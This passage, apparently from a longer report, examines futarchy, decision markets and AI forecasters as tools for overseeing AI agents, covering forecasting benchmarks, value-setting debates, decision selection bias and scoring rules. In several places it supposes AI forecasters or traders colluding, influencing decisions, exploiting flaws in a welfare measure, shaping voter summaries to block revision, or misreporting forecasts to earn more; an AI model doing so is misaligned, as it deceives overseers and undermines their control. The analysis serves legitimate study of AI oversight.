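Much of the paper is about how to keep the system from acquiring goals of its own. The system would train on a fixed set of data by adjusting only its own parameters, so it could not improve its training score by changing the world. It would keep no memory between questions, and it would hold many theories at once, giving more weight to short ones that fit the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that a theory with a hidden agenda would have to be longer to describe that agenda, and every ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the data are considered. Users could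 also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, to guard against self-fulfilling forecasts.

Like futarchy, the design is least reliable about options that seem to have no chance of being chosen. If a question assumes an event to which the system gives zero probability, the conditional probability is undefined, so any answer satisfies the training objective.

Adding a market would mainly give outsiders a reason to correct mistakes. The Scientist AI is a research plan, and its strongest guarantees apply only as computing power grows without limit. A real version would be an approximation, and if it consistently underestimated one kind of risk, nobody else would gain by pointing that out without a market. With a market, an engineer who knows that a backup server has failed twice this month could profit by trading if prices didn't reflect the problem, even if no record of it reached the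 predictor's data. A market also lets people who distrust one developer rely on another's model.

The drawback is that traders want to make money. Paying AI forecasters for results may bring back the goals that Bengio and colleagues try to keep out, including a motive to influence the decision or collude. The two designs could be combined, since Buterin's rules don't stop anyone from submitting a Scientist AI's forecasts, but the other players would still have their own motives.

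### How well AI systems forecast ordinary events

This case assumes that AI systems can forecast well. On ordinary questions about future events, they caught up with very good human forecasters during 2026. That September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Metaculus is a website that scores forecasts on topics from elections to company results. People were still competitive in the contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot leading on 20 August with 661 points, a person second with 621, and AIs in five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

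Metaculus also pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

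In the same results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the team of ten did. Opening a market of AIs to everyone therefore helps only if the rules give more weight to better forecasters. Futarchy does this through wealth, because good traders have more to bet with. Distilled human judgement does it by giving more weight to the lists that fit the jury's judgements.

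Another comparison comes from ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI had likely matched people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Answering 50% to every question scores 50 on the test, and perfect foresight scores 100. By October, according to Harford, the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8, compared with 68.9 for a typical superforecaster and 62.8 for an ordinary person. The human scores date from 2024, when the questions were different, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty. The best AI systems still fall far short of perfect foresight and are often wrong.

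### How well they forecast the effects of a policy

Futarchy requires answers to harder, conditional questions about what would happen if somebody made a particular choice. AI systems can at least attempt thousands of these without the refunds that make conditional markets awkward to run. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

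The most encouraging evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave language models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no internet access, and the results came out after their training data ended. Over 862 forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies from person to person. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 0.8 points. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082, or about 1.2 points.

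The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time.

However, the results of a randomised trial are easier to forecast than those of a national policy. The researchers have written down in detail what they will do and to whom, and the control group shows what happens without the treatment. A national policy has neither advantage. Vivalt also had to leave out about half of the effects she could have tested, mostly because the published result didn't match the planned question closely enough. She compared the models with simple rules of thumb, so her results don't show whether they would beat a government's own economists.

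*No Note Is an Island* (2026) tests how well language models and twelve people forecast 40 outcomes of five policy changes affecting crowdsourced fact-checking on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The policies had no control group, so the answer key relies on a statistical model that estimates from earlier data what would have happened without each change. Differences of up to 20% from that estimate count as no change. The answer key is therefore also an estimate, and 40 questions about five events provide much less evidence than 40 separate policies would.

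A simulated world avoids that difficulty because a researcher can save it, change one thing and run it again. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) do this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete over centuries. In two small tests, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, then scored forecasts against what happened in the altered game. They report a positive average "intervention gain" for all nine models in both tests, but call this part of their work a demonstration.

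Lee and colleagues' results on ordinary questions in the game give reason for caution about long-range forecasts. The models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. These were older models, such as GPT-5.1, and newer ones may do better. Lee and colleagues also cite a companion study, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), on forecasts of how much gold a civilisation would hold. At the longest ranges, the amount fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast about half the time, instead of the 10% of the time that the forecast implied. That kind of error is a concern for an overseer who asks about rare disasters.

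### One software change at two prices

Suppose the forecasts are good. An AI agent proposes a change to a company's software that would save staff 500 hours of work, but AI forecasters estimate that it would raise the chance of a serious outage from 1% to 4%. To compare the two effects, the company has to decide how many hours of lost work would be as bad as an outage.

| | Make the change | Leave the software alone |
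|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 500 | 0 |
| Chance of an outage | 4% | 1% |
| Expected value if an outage costs 10,000 hours | 500 − 400 = 100 | −100 |
| Expected value if an outage costs 20,000 hours | 500 − 800 = −300 | −200 |

The company accepts the change at 10,000 hours and rejects it at 20,000, although the forecasts are the same. The threshold is 500 ÷ 0.03, or about 16,700 hours. Forecasters can help estimate how long repairs would take, but people should decide how much weight to give the customers who couldn't reach the service.

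People could also state their values as a limit, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. If the company tolerates at most a 2% chance of an outage, it rejects the change whichever of the two figures it uses for the harm of an outage. If that figure is 10,000 hours, the company gives up an expected gain of 200 hours, which may be reasonable if nobody trusts the figure.

The example also shows how precise a forecast may have to be. If, at the higher price, the true chance of an outage is 4% but the forecaster says 3%, the change appears to be worth 500 − 600, or −100. That is better than −200, so the company wrongly accepts the change. The expected penalty for this error under the Brier score is only 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. If the company pays the forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times its score, the forecaster loses an average of ten cents for an error that leaves the company worse off by the equivalent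 of 100 hours.

Experience would also be slow to expose the error, because the two forecasts differ by only one expected outage over 100 similar changes. The company could use a scoring rule that puts more money at stake for errors near a 3.5% chance of an outage, the point at which its decision would change. To find that point, though, it must first decide what price to put on an outage.

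## The case against separating goals from forecasts

A company deciding what price to put on an outage will probably first ask what outages do. If it learns that one would cut off an emergency helpline, it will raise the price. The price is a value judgment, but it changed because of a new fact. Supporters of futarchy can answer that the company should have put a value on helpline calls instead, and left forecasters to estimate how many an outage would block. Doubters reply that people can't list everything they care about before they know what is at stake.

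### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's, raised the objection in a 2007 blog post, *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* He wrote that he didn't think values and beliefs "can be so easily separated", and that he would bet against futarchy. Elsewhere in the post, he said Hanson was much more attached than Cowen himself was to the distinction between facts and values, and to the idea that facts are separate from the theories people use to describe them. These remarks suggest an argument, but Cowen gave the objection only one sentence and didn't spell the argument out.

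People often learn what they want by seeing what they can have. Suppose the hospital manager asks for stocked wards at low cost, and her forecasters favour a plan in which nurses count supplies at the end of every shift. She realises only then how much she cares about nurses' time. She left it out of her measure because nobody had yet proposed a plan that would take so much of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar view of politics among defenders of deliberative democracy, who hold that people's ideas of justice and the common good can improve through debate.

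Sometimes people even lack the concept they would need. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano gives the example of sexual harassment. For a long time people didn't think that free-wheeling sexual talk in an office could intimidate women, and the women themselves may not have had a clear idea of how it silenced them. Working out the concept and learning something about the effects took decades. Christiano uses the case to show that people with the right ideals can still create an oppressive society. It also supports Cowen's argument, because legislators who cared about equality at work before anyone had the concept could not have put harassment into a welfare measure.

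People care about means as well as ends. A city might cut burglary by lighting its streets or by opening everyone's post. Most residents would prefer the lighting even if both prevented the same number of burglaries at the same cost, but a measure that counts only burglaries and cost would rank the two equally.

A person can also be mistaken about what his own values require. *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015) cites Emma Bullock's case of a Muslim patient who wrongly thinks that an intravenous drip would break his fast. If legislators simply recorded this patient's wishes, they would write a factual error into the measure. Ivanković is more concerned with framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on how the same choice is described. Voters might accept a plan described as having a 96% chance of avoiding an outage but reject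 the same plan described as having a 4% chance of causing one. Whoever words the question therefore has some control over the goal, and in AI oversight that could easily be the AI system that summarises the options.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied on his blog the same day that he didn't disagree. He wrote that he had "never said fact-value separation was easy", and he thought he and Cowen both saw decision markets as worth trying on a small scale. He also granted Cowen's point that besides choosing policies, democracy lets people express themselves and helps hold a country together. In the futarchy paper, Hanson had already considered voters who care more about how a vote makes them look or feel than about what it does. He argued that if people voted only on values, they would express their values instead of their beliefs about policy, and that it wasn't clear why that would be worse.

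His paper also has an answer on means. The "outcomes" in the welfare measure can include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, apart from any further results. Suppose that opening suspicious post would prevent 100 burglaries a year and that officials would open 5,000 letters. If the measure subtracts one point for each burglary and *k* points for each opened letter, the programme changes the score by

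100 − 5,000*k*.

Traders should approve the programme if *k* is below 0.02, meaning that people consider an opened letter less than a fiftieth as bad as a burglary. Anyone who thinks the state must never open private letters will reject the whole calculation. For such cases, Hanson proposes constitutional rights that courts enforce.

It is hard to decide which actions belong in the measure. Hanson would have courts enforce a ban on writing policies into the measure, and the ban applies where a policy is justified by other measurable outcomes. Some people object to the government opening letters whatever the effects, which is a value. Others object because they think it frightens people out of criticising the government, which is a forecast that traders should make. Many object for both reasons and could not say how much each one matters to them. A judge would have to separate the two, and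 Cowen doubts that anyone can do so cleanly.

Speculators could also help legislators compare rival definitions of welfare, in a variation that Hanson credits to Peter McCluskey. Representatives would pick a range of hypothetical choices between national outcomes, and private groups would propose welfare formulas. A jury or the legislature would later decide a random sample of the choices, and the official formula would be the one that speculators expected to disagree least often with those verdicts. This is close to Buterin's distilled human judgement. People don't have to state a weight for nurses' time, because they only say which of two hospitals they prefer. But the descriptions of the hospitals have to mention nurses' time, so somebody must already have thought of it.

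People could also judge each policy after seeing how it turned out. The law professor Michael Abramowicz proposed a system of this kind, called predictocracy, in which markets forecast what later evaluators will decide. Hanson quotes him as saying it isn't clear in advance whether legislators' errors in writing a formula would be worse than evaluators' errors in judging a policy. Later evaluators would know about problems that nobody foresaw, but they would also have to work out how much of the outcome the policy caused, and they may be bad at it.

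Futarchy itself still has a gap, because prices don't include the reasons behind a forecast. If welfare contracts trade at 0.62 with a school reform and 0.58 without it, a legislator learns that traders expect the reform to improve welfare. She doesn't learn that it would close most village schools, so she never discovers that she objects to closing them. Hanson treats this missing explanation as a convenience. He answers the worry that people enjoy their political illusions by pointing out that prices need not reveal the speculators' reasoning.

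His veto market fills part of the gap. A trader who foresees an outcry over village schools can bet that legislators will change the definition of welfare within the year, and that the reform will score badly under the new definition. This works for objections people will soon hold, but it would not have helped with harassment. An overseer with AI forecasters can more simply ask them to list everything a plan is likely to change, including things the measure leaves out.

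### Christiano's division of labour

Christiano has defended a similar division of work, without the betting, since the 1990s. He was responding to Plato, who thought that government needs specialists and that democracy cannot rely on them. Christiano answers that citizens are "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims and everyone else faithfully pursues them. The aims must be reasonably definite, and citizens must also decide the trade-offs when aims conflict. Ivanković explains that in practice citizens do this mostly by choosing between packages of aims that parties and civic groups have prepared.

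Christiano divides goals from forecasts as Hanson does, but for a different reason. Hanson leaves values to voters because he thinks democracy fails mainly in how it handles information. Christiano's reason for leaving aims to citizens is that there is no publicly accepted test of who understands values best. Some people may well understand them better than others, but everyone else would see an official ranking as a way of favouring the interests of those at the top. This argument would still apply if an AI system gave excellent moral advice. Citizens could listen to it, but they would have no agreed test by which to put it in charge.

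Christiano asks for more than a clear line, however, because experts may pursue their own aims. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) describes the four safeguards he relies on. The first is solidarity, meaning that citizens can trust experts who share their political and moral aims. The second is overlapping understanding. An economist can explain much of a theory to a policy analyst, who can explain some of it to a journalist, who can explain the main points to readers, and people along the way know enough to catch some errors. The third is competition between experts with rival politics, who look for evidence that their opponents have ignored. The fourth is sanctions, such as losing their posts, for experts who are careless or unfaithful.

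Christiano used to think it was enough for these safeguards to work, even if citizens didn't know they did. Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that this requires blind trust from citizens. He now says citizens need reasonable confidence that experts are pursuing the citizens' aims, some warning when experts are not, and the ability to respond. They don't have to master the subject to have these. If a party relies on bad science, other scientists have reasons to say so publicly, and voters can hear the complaint even if they can't check the equations.

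Futarchy does well on competition and sanctions, since anyone can bet against a bad forecast and the person who made it loses money. It does less for solidarity and understanding, because speculators need not share the public's aims or explain themselves to anybody. Hanson thinks payment makes shared aims unnecessary. That is plausible for everything in the measure, but nobody pays traders to study what it leaves out. An adviser who sympathised with the hospital's staff would probably mention that the new plan will exhaust the nurses, while a trader paid on stock levels and cost has no reason to.

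AI forecasters could change the balance. They can explain a forecast in as much detail as the manager wants, which traders rarely do. But an explanation only helps if someone near the start of the chain can check it, and there may be no such person if the forecaster draws on far more knowledge than any of the staff have.

### Kaufman's question

Even if these safeguards worked and the forecasts were honest, accurate and easy to follow, supporters would still need to answer Jeff Kaufman's question of why people who fear an AI with a written goal would welcome a market with one. His *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* starts from the difficulty of writing values down. People agree that suffering is bad, but it is hard to say whether going blind is worse than losing a leg, or how much worse a death at twelve is than a death at eighty. A measure will include things that merely tend to accompany what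 people care about, and the easiest way for a powerful optimiser to raise the score may be to increase those things without increasing what people care about.

When a reader asked what could go wrong under futarchy, Kaufman gave the example of childcare. A parent who looks after his own child adds nothing to GDP. But if he pays a neighbour $20,000 a year to do it, and she pays him $20,000 a year to do whatever she would otherwise have been doing, GDP rises by $40,000. Neither has gained any money and the same amount of work gets done, but the child now spends the day with a neighbour instead of a parent.

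Traders in a market on GDP would be right to forecast a rise from a policy that encouraged such swaps, so better forecasting would not prevent the mistake. Hanson does mention home production (unpaid work such as childcare) as a promising addition to GDP, and counting it would remove the gain from this swap. But Kaufman is also concerned about gaps that nobody has noticed yet. He thinks GDP per person is one of the best measures of how a country is doing, and often better than attempts to measure welfare more directly, as long as nobody tries too hard to raise it.

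### Whether the replies hold for fast and capable AIs

Readers who disagreed with Kaufman said that a futarchy works at human speed and has fewer ways to act than a superintelligent AI, that people can ignore its absurd decisions, and that voters can keep revising its goal. These readers assumed that humans would do the trading and make most of the proposals.

Whether futarchy runs at human speed depends on its rules as well as its traders. If a price gap must last two weeks before a proposal passes, faster traders can't shorten the wait. But Hanson would let traders approve quicker rules for smaller decisions, and an overseer of AI agents would want such rules. If AI forecasters cleared 1,000 small changes a day and people reviewed the measure of success once a quarter, about 90,000 changes would go through between reviews.

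A futarchy can only accept or reject what somebody proposes, which limits how it can act. People might propose a few dozen policies a year, and few of those would happen to exploit a flaw in the measure. But AI systems could search millions of possible policies for the ones that raise the score most, and exploiting flaws is an easy way to raise it.

Accurate forecasts also make small flaws in the welfare measure easier to exploit. Hanson's threshold for adopting a policy is twice the bid-ask spread, so a narrower spread lets through both small real improvements and policies that only raise the measure. A childcare policy that would raise measured welfare by 0.01 but do no good fails when the spread is 0.01, because the threshold is 0.02. If AI traders narrow the spread to 0.002, the threshold falls to 0.004 and the policy passes.

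People could ignore absurd results from a market that only gives advice, but futarchy's prices are binding. Even with an advisory market, people would have to recognise the absurdity. That would be easy with compulsory cash-swapping, but Kaufman's childcare policy would look like an ordinary subsidy for working parents, and employment figures would improve. A capable AI could find plans whose faults are even harder to see. The meaning of the prices also changes if traders expect people to overrule some decisions.

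The best reply is that voters can revise the goal, and this can still hold if AI systems replace markets as the forecasters. Kaufman's critics were contrasting futarchy with a superintelligence whose goal could never be changed. If an AI forecaster uses a measure that people can rewrite the next year, they can correct a fault, provided they notice it and act before the damage is permanent. Hanson concedes that voters may be too slow when a decision is hard to undo, which is why he adds the veto market.

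Revision may also meet resistance from those who profit from the old measure. Hanson would have the agencies keep publishing values for past definitions of welfare until the bets on them have settled, so a new definition wouldn't cancel anybody's contracts, but it could make them worth less. Someone holding contracts on GDP loses money if a new measure leads the country to choose more leisure and less output. A human speculator might write to a newspaper to oppose the change. AI traders with the same contracts would have the same incentive, and if the same systems also prepared the summaries that voters read, they would have a much better chance of keeping the old measure.

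## Whether conditional forecasts show what a decision would cause

A futarchy can choose badly even with a good measure of welfare and honest forecasters. A conditional price estimates how high welfare will be if the government adopts a policy, but the government needs to know how much the policy would change welfare. The two can differ whenever the decision is evidence of something else that affects welfare.

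Suppose a company's share price depends mostly on whether a secret product works, and traders think there is a 50% chance that it does. Replacing the chief executive would add $2 to the share price either way. The board will learn whether the product works before it decides whether to replace him, and traders expect it to keep him 90% of the time if the product works and 10% of the time if it fails.

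| | He stays | He leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Share price if the product works | $60 | $62 |
| Share price if the product fails | $40 | $42 |
| Average, if his fate had no link to the product | $50 | $52 |
| Price in the conditional market | $58 | $44 |

In the cases where he stays, the product works nine times out of ten, so a "stay" share is worth 0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $40, or $58. That is $14 more than the price if he is dismissed, even though dismissing him would help. The traders have made no mistake, because anyone who ignored the clue and sold "stay" shares at $52 would lose an average of $6 on each.

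Statisticians write E[*W*|A] for expected welfare given that A happens, and E[*W*|do(A)] for expected welfare if someone intervenes to make A happen. Hanson calls the error of treating the first as the second "decision selection bias". He discussed it in a talk in October 1999 and listed it first among the potential problems with conditional markets in his 2002 lecture slides.

The bias can arise even when everyone has the same information. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, imagines Americans using a market to ask whether Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush is more likely to bring a North Korean nuclear attack. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, everyone knows what happens in each, and the choice of president makes no difference in any of them. Two of the seven end in an attack, so the risk is 2/7 whoever is elected. But Clinton wins in three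 of the states, one of which ends in an attack, while Bush wins in four, one of which does. The market's forecast is therefore 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, and voters who follow it choose Bush even though electing him doesn't lower the risk. The forecasts differ because whether Kim Jong-un stays in power affects both the election and the risk of war.

Traders could bet separately on the cases where Kim stays in power and where he falls. Under either candidate, the risk is 1/2 if he stays and zero if he falls. He stays in four of the seven states, so the overall risk is 2/7 for both candidates. But each further yes-or-no factor doubles the number of markets, so ten factors would need 1,024 markets for each candidate, and people would have to agree on which factors matter. Anders_H's other remedy was for the country to commit in advance to choosing by the prices alone. Another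 blogger, Dynomight, used an example with two coins to show that this commitment isn't enough.

### Dynomight's two coins

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that lands the same way every time, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. A is therefore the better choice for getting heads, by one percentage point. People trade contracts on both coins. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price, and those contracts pay $1 each if it lands heads. Buyers of the other coin's contracts get their money back.

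Now suppose that everyone will learn the truth about B a day before trading closes, and that someone has already bought a contract on B for 90 cents.

| What traders learn about B | What follows | The buyer's result |
|---|---|---|
| It always lands heads (59%) | B's price rises, and the organiser flips B | +10 cents |
| It always lands tails (41%) | B's price collapses, and the organiser flips A | Refund |

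The buyer can't lose money at any price below a dollar, so B's early price should rise far above 59 cents. Even if the organiser went against the news and flipped the wrong coin 10% of the time, the early price would still be about 93 cents.

Bolton Bailey, a reader of the blog, ran this as a real market. Dynomight reported that traders bid B's price far above A's, although everybody knew that A was more likely to land heads. By the close, the news had come out and the prices were right. The test confirmed that early prices can be badly wrong, but in that market they would not have led to a bad choice. It was a single market built to produce the bias, so it is weak evidence of how large the bias would be in a market on a school reform.

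Dynomight then described a version in which the final prices are wrong too. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading at once, a 2 reveals whether B always lands heads, and any other number changes nothing. Trading is therefore as likely to end before the reveal as after it, so in 200 runs it would end first in about 100. If B's price is higher, the organiser flips B in all 100 of those runs and gets 59 heads. In the other 100, the reveal comes first, and the organiser flips B only in the 59 where it always lands heads. Contracts on B stand in 159 runs and pay in 118 of them, so each is worth about 74 cents. That is more than A's 60 cents, so the organiser flips the worse coin whenever trading ends before the reveal.

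The loss in this example is only one percentage point, but it could be much larger. If the chance that B always lands heads were 43%, its contracts would stand in 143 runs and pay in 86, which would make them worth just over 60 cents. The organiser would then choose a 43% chance of heads over a 60% chance.

### Why a different payout formula doesn't help

One might hope to fix the problem by paying traders differently. Dynomight proved that no payout formula can do it under certain conditions. Let *x* be what a trader pays, *y* the final market price and *z* the outcome. The payout can be any function *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), with one restriction: if the final price is below some cutoff, the trader gets *x* back. Take two people with these beliefs about a coin:

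| | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the final price reaches the cutoff | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of heads if it does | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of heads if it doesn't | 10% | 50% |
| Overall chance of heads | 40% | 60% |

The theorem also requires the two bidders to agree on the probability of each combination of final price and outcome above the cutoff. They then disagree only about cases that end in a refund, so every payout formula gives them the same expected payout for any given bid. They will make the same bids even though one believes the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads and the other believes 60%, so no formula can reward both for bidding what they believe.

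The proof covers only markets that always cancel when the final price is below the cutoff, so it doesn't rule out schemes that sometimes flip the coin anyway. It also assumes that traders expect the final price to reveal something about the coin. A trader who expects to learn nothing from it gives heads the same probability whether the price ends above or below the cutoff, and ordinary refunds already reward her for bidding that probability.

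### Hanson's conditions for avoiding the bias

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that both coin games give heavily biased prices and that it would be a mistake to base decisions on a naive reading of them. But he argues that the bias arises only if relevant information arrives after traders set the price and before somebody makes a decision that the information can affect. He thinks practical versions of futarchy can avoid this.

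One of his methods is to open the market to people who know what the decision-makers know. A director who has learned that the secret product works would buy "stay" shares until they reached $60, but would have little reason to buy "leave" shares, because the exchange will probably refund them. Other traders can work out from the $60 price that the product works and bid "leave" shares up towards $62, but they have little reason to, because they would probably be refunded too. If they don't, the director's trades make the comparison worse, with "stay" at $60 and "leave" still at $44.

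Another method, which Hanson suggests in his blog post *Decision Selection Bias*, is to measure prices over a short, announced period and pay traders more for information just before it begins, so that news comes out before the measurement. This is hard to reconcile with his two-week test for national policy, because news that arrives in the second week can change a decision that traders have been pricing since the first. A shorter period leaves less time for news to arrive, but it gives chance price movements more weight.

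If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would add a market on waiting. In the second coin game, traders would price flipping A, flipping B and deciding later just before each possible decision. Suppose waiting were certain to reveal whether B always lands heads. There would be a 59% chance that it does, and if it didn't, the organiser could flip A, which has a 60% chance of heads. The chance of heads after waiting would be 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, compared with 60% for flipping A now and 59% for flipping B now. B's price had been too high because it included some of the value of waiting, which traders would now price separately.

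Hanson also thinks the bias seldom reverses a decision. In the same post he draws an oval in which each point is a possible pair of share prices, one with the chief executive and one without. He supposes that the board knows the exact point while traders know only the oval's shape. For one carefully chosen oval, the market prices favour keeping an executive whom the company should dismiss. He draws many other ovals and finds that this outcome is rare. The drawings show that a reversal needs a particular pattern of correlation, but not how often real decisions have that pattern. The bias would also return if officials could overrule the market and did so because of information that traders lacked.

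### A bronze bull in Times Square

A critic of futarchy argued in January 2026 that letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the bias, because traders hold different pieces of information. For example, someone might propose spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe the market approves such extravagant projects only when the economy is strong, they will take approval as a sign of a strong economy, which makes contracts that pay on approval more valuable.

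Suppose welfare will be 0.70 in good times and 0.50 in bad times, the two are equally likely, and the bull lowers welfare by 0.01. If traders expect approval in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, welfare given approval is 0.66 − 0.01, or 0.65, and welfare given rejection is 0.54. The bull therefore wins easily, even though it lowers welfare. Conversely, a useful bank bailout could lose because traders would take its approval as a sign of a coming crisis. The critic calls such beliefs superstitions and expects them to last, since a trader who ignores what approval reveals will lose money.

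Whether these prices would last depends on what traders still don't know at the end. Suppose the decision is a minute away and everyone knows that times are good. Approving the bull would give welfare of 0.69 and rejecting it would give 0.70, yet the rejection contract still trades at 0.54. A trader could buy rejection contracts until the gap closed, which would stop the bull, and collect $0.70 on each. Everyone who sold to her because of the superstition would lose money. But she needs enough money to close the gap, and she must be confident that the sellers don't know of bad news she has missed. She can't be confident of that while information is still scattered among traders.

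Hanson's case therefore assumes that nearly everything traders know has reached the prices by the time of the decision, while the critic's assumes that much of it hasn't. The critic's model doesn't settle this, because the critic assumed the approval rates for good and bad times instead of deriving them from how traders behave. Hanson has said that theory has limits here and that he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

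Some defenders of futarchy question whether the bias is a flaw. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the option whose adoption would be the best news, and some philosophers think this is the right way to choose in general. Even so, a city that paid for the bull would have spent its money without strengthening its economy.

### Making some decisions at random

Both Hanson and Dynomight accept that random decisions solve the problem in principle. If a coin toss decides whether a chief executive stays, traders learn nothing from the decision about his company's products. But a little randomness helps much only if the contracts are written to use it. Suppose the company tosses a coin in 5% of cases and leaves the rest to the board. If trades stand after either kind of decision, the "stay" price moves only from $58 to $57.60 and the "leave" price from $44 to $44.40. If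 trades stand only when the coin decides, the prices should be the correct ones, $50 for "stay" and $52 for "leave".

One of Hanson's designs works in the second way. A government rolls two dice, and if both show a one (a 1 in 36 chance), it tosses a coin to decide whether to change the policy. It then looks at prices in markets that count only if the coin was tossed.

He has also proposed a version that should do less harm, in which a futarchy randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, because skipping a good change now and then usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. A reader replied, correctly, that the market would still have to be conditional on the rejection being random. If 1,000 proposals come up and half would normally pass, there will be 500 ordinary rejections and 25 random ones, so a contract that settles after any rejection will mostly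 reflect the ordinary kind. Even with the right contract, random rejections improve only the forecast of what happens without a change.

*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* defends a more extreme version, in which the organiser cancels the market 99.9% of the time and decides at random the other 0.1%. Prices should then show what each option would cause, and the organiser can use them to decide whenever the market is cancelled. Traders would have to tie up money in bets that are almost always cancelled. To address this, an organiser with 1,000 questions could let people stake the same money in every market and announce that only one, picked at random, will count.

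Commenters pointed out that this works only if the decision-maker agrees to take part. Someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't make Apple toss a coin over whether to sue. People can also randomise only whether they attempt something, so a market could estimate the effect of trying to write a book but not of finishing one. The largest worry is that traders who want a particular decision could push its price up at little risk, since their bets would almost always be cancelled.

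### Paying one forecaster for several options

An overseer might avoid some of these difficulties by using a single AI forecaster. Information would not be scattered among traders, and she could ask the forecaster directly what each option would cause. But she still has to train or reward it for accuracy, and she will see the result of only the option she picks.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how paying experts to improve forecasts can reward lying when those forecasts determine a decision. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to be profitable according to the final forecasts. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees with the wind forecast but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays him according to how much he improves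 the forecast for the option it chooses. If he reports honestly, the company chooses wind and he earns nothing, because he left that forecast unchanged. He can expect to earn more by falsely reporting a chance below 1/3 for wind, so that the company chooses solar and pays him for correcting its forecast.

If the forecaster is honest, the company chooses wind, and he expects to earn nothing because he has not improved the wind forecast. If he claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and he earns money for correcting the solar forecast, with an expected score of 2/9 under a standard scoring rule. He loses nothing by lying about wind, because nobody tests that claim, but the company's chance of profit is 33% instead of 40%.

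The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm had noticed this problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision-maker always takes whichever option the forecasts favour, no scoring rule can make honest forecasts about every option the expert's single best strategy. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that a decision market can give that incentive only if every option has some chance, however small, of being chosen. They also showed how to calculate the payment, which is the chosen option's score under an ordinary proper scoring rule divided by the probability that this option would be chosen.

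Suppose the company takes the favoured option 95% of the time and the other 5%, and that a forecast of either should earn $600.

| Option | Chance of being chosen | Payment if chosen | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 95% | $600 ÷ 0.95 = about $632 | $600 |
| Other | 5% | $600 × 20 = $12,000 | $600 |

The forecaster now has as much to gain from accuracy about the unlikely option as about the favoured one, and nothing to gain by influencing which is chosen. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the rest unless the questions graded less often count for proportionately more.

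In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), simulated agents take turns revising one another's forecasts. A decision-maker then draws an action at random and scores the agents by this method. An overseer could in principle train AI forecasters the same way.

To give forecasters an incentive to be honest, the overseer must sometimes do what she thinks is wrong. In the energy example this does little harm, because choosing solar 5% of the time lowers the average chance of profit by about a third of a percentage point. It would be unacceptable if one of the options might cut off an emergency helpline. Choosing the bad option less often doesn't solve the problem, because an option with a 0.1% chance of being chosen needs its payments multiplied by 1,000, which makes them very erratic. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision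 Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would pass this financial risk to a third party, but insurance would not make the dangerous action safe to try.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an overseer who asks an expert to recommend an option and forecast its result, and who always follows the recommendation rather than sometimes choosing at random. They prove that she can reward him for recommending the best option and for honestly stating how good he expects the result to be on her own scale, but not for any other detail of the result. For example, suppose the best option has four equally likely outcomes and a bad option has one certain outcome. Under the Brier score, written so that higher is better, an honest forecast earns an average of 0.25 for the best option and 1 for the bad one. An expert rewarded by this score would recommend the bad option because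 it is easier to predict.

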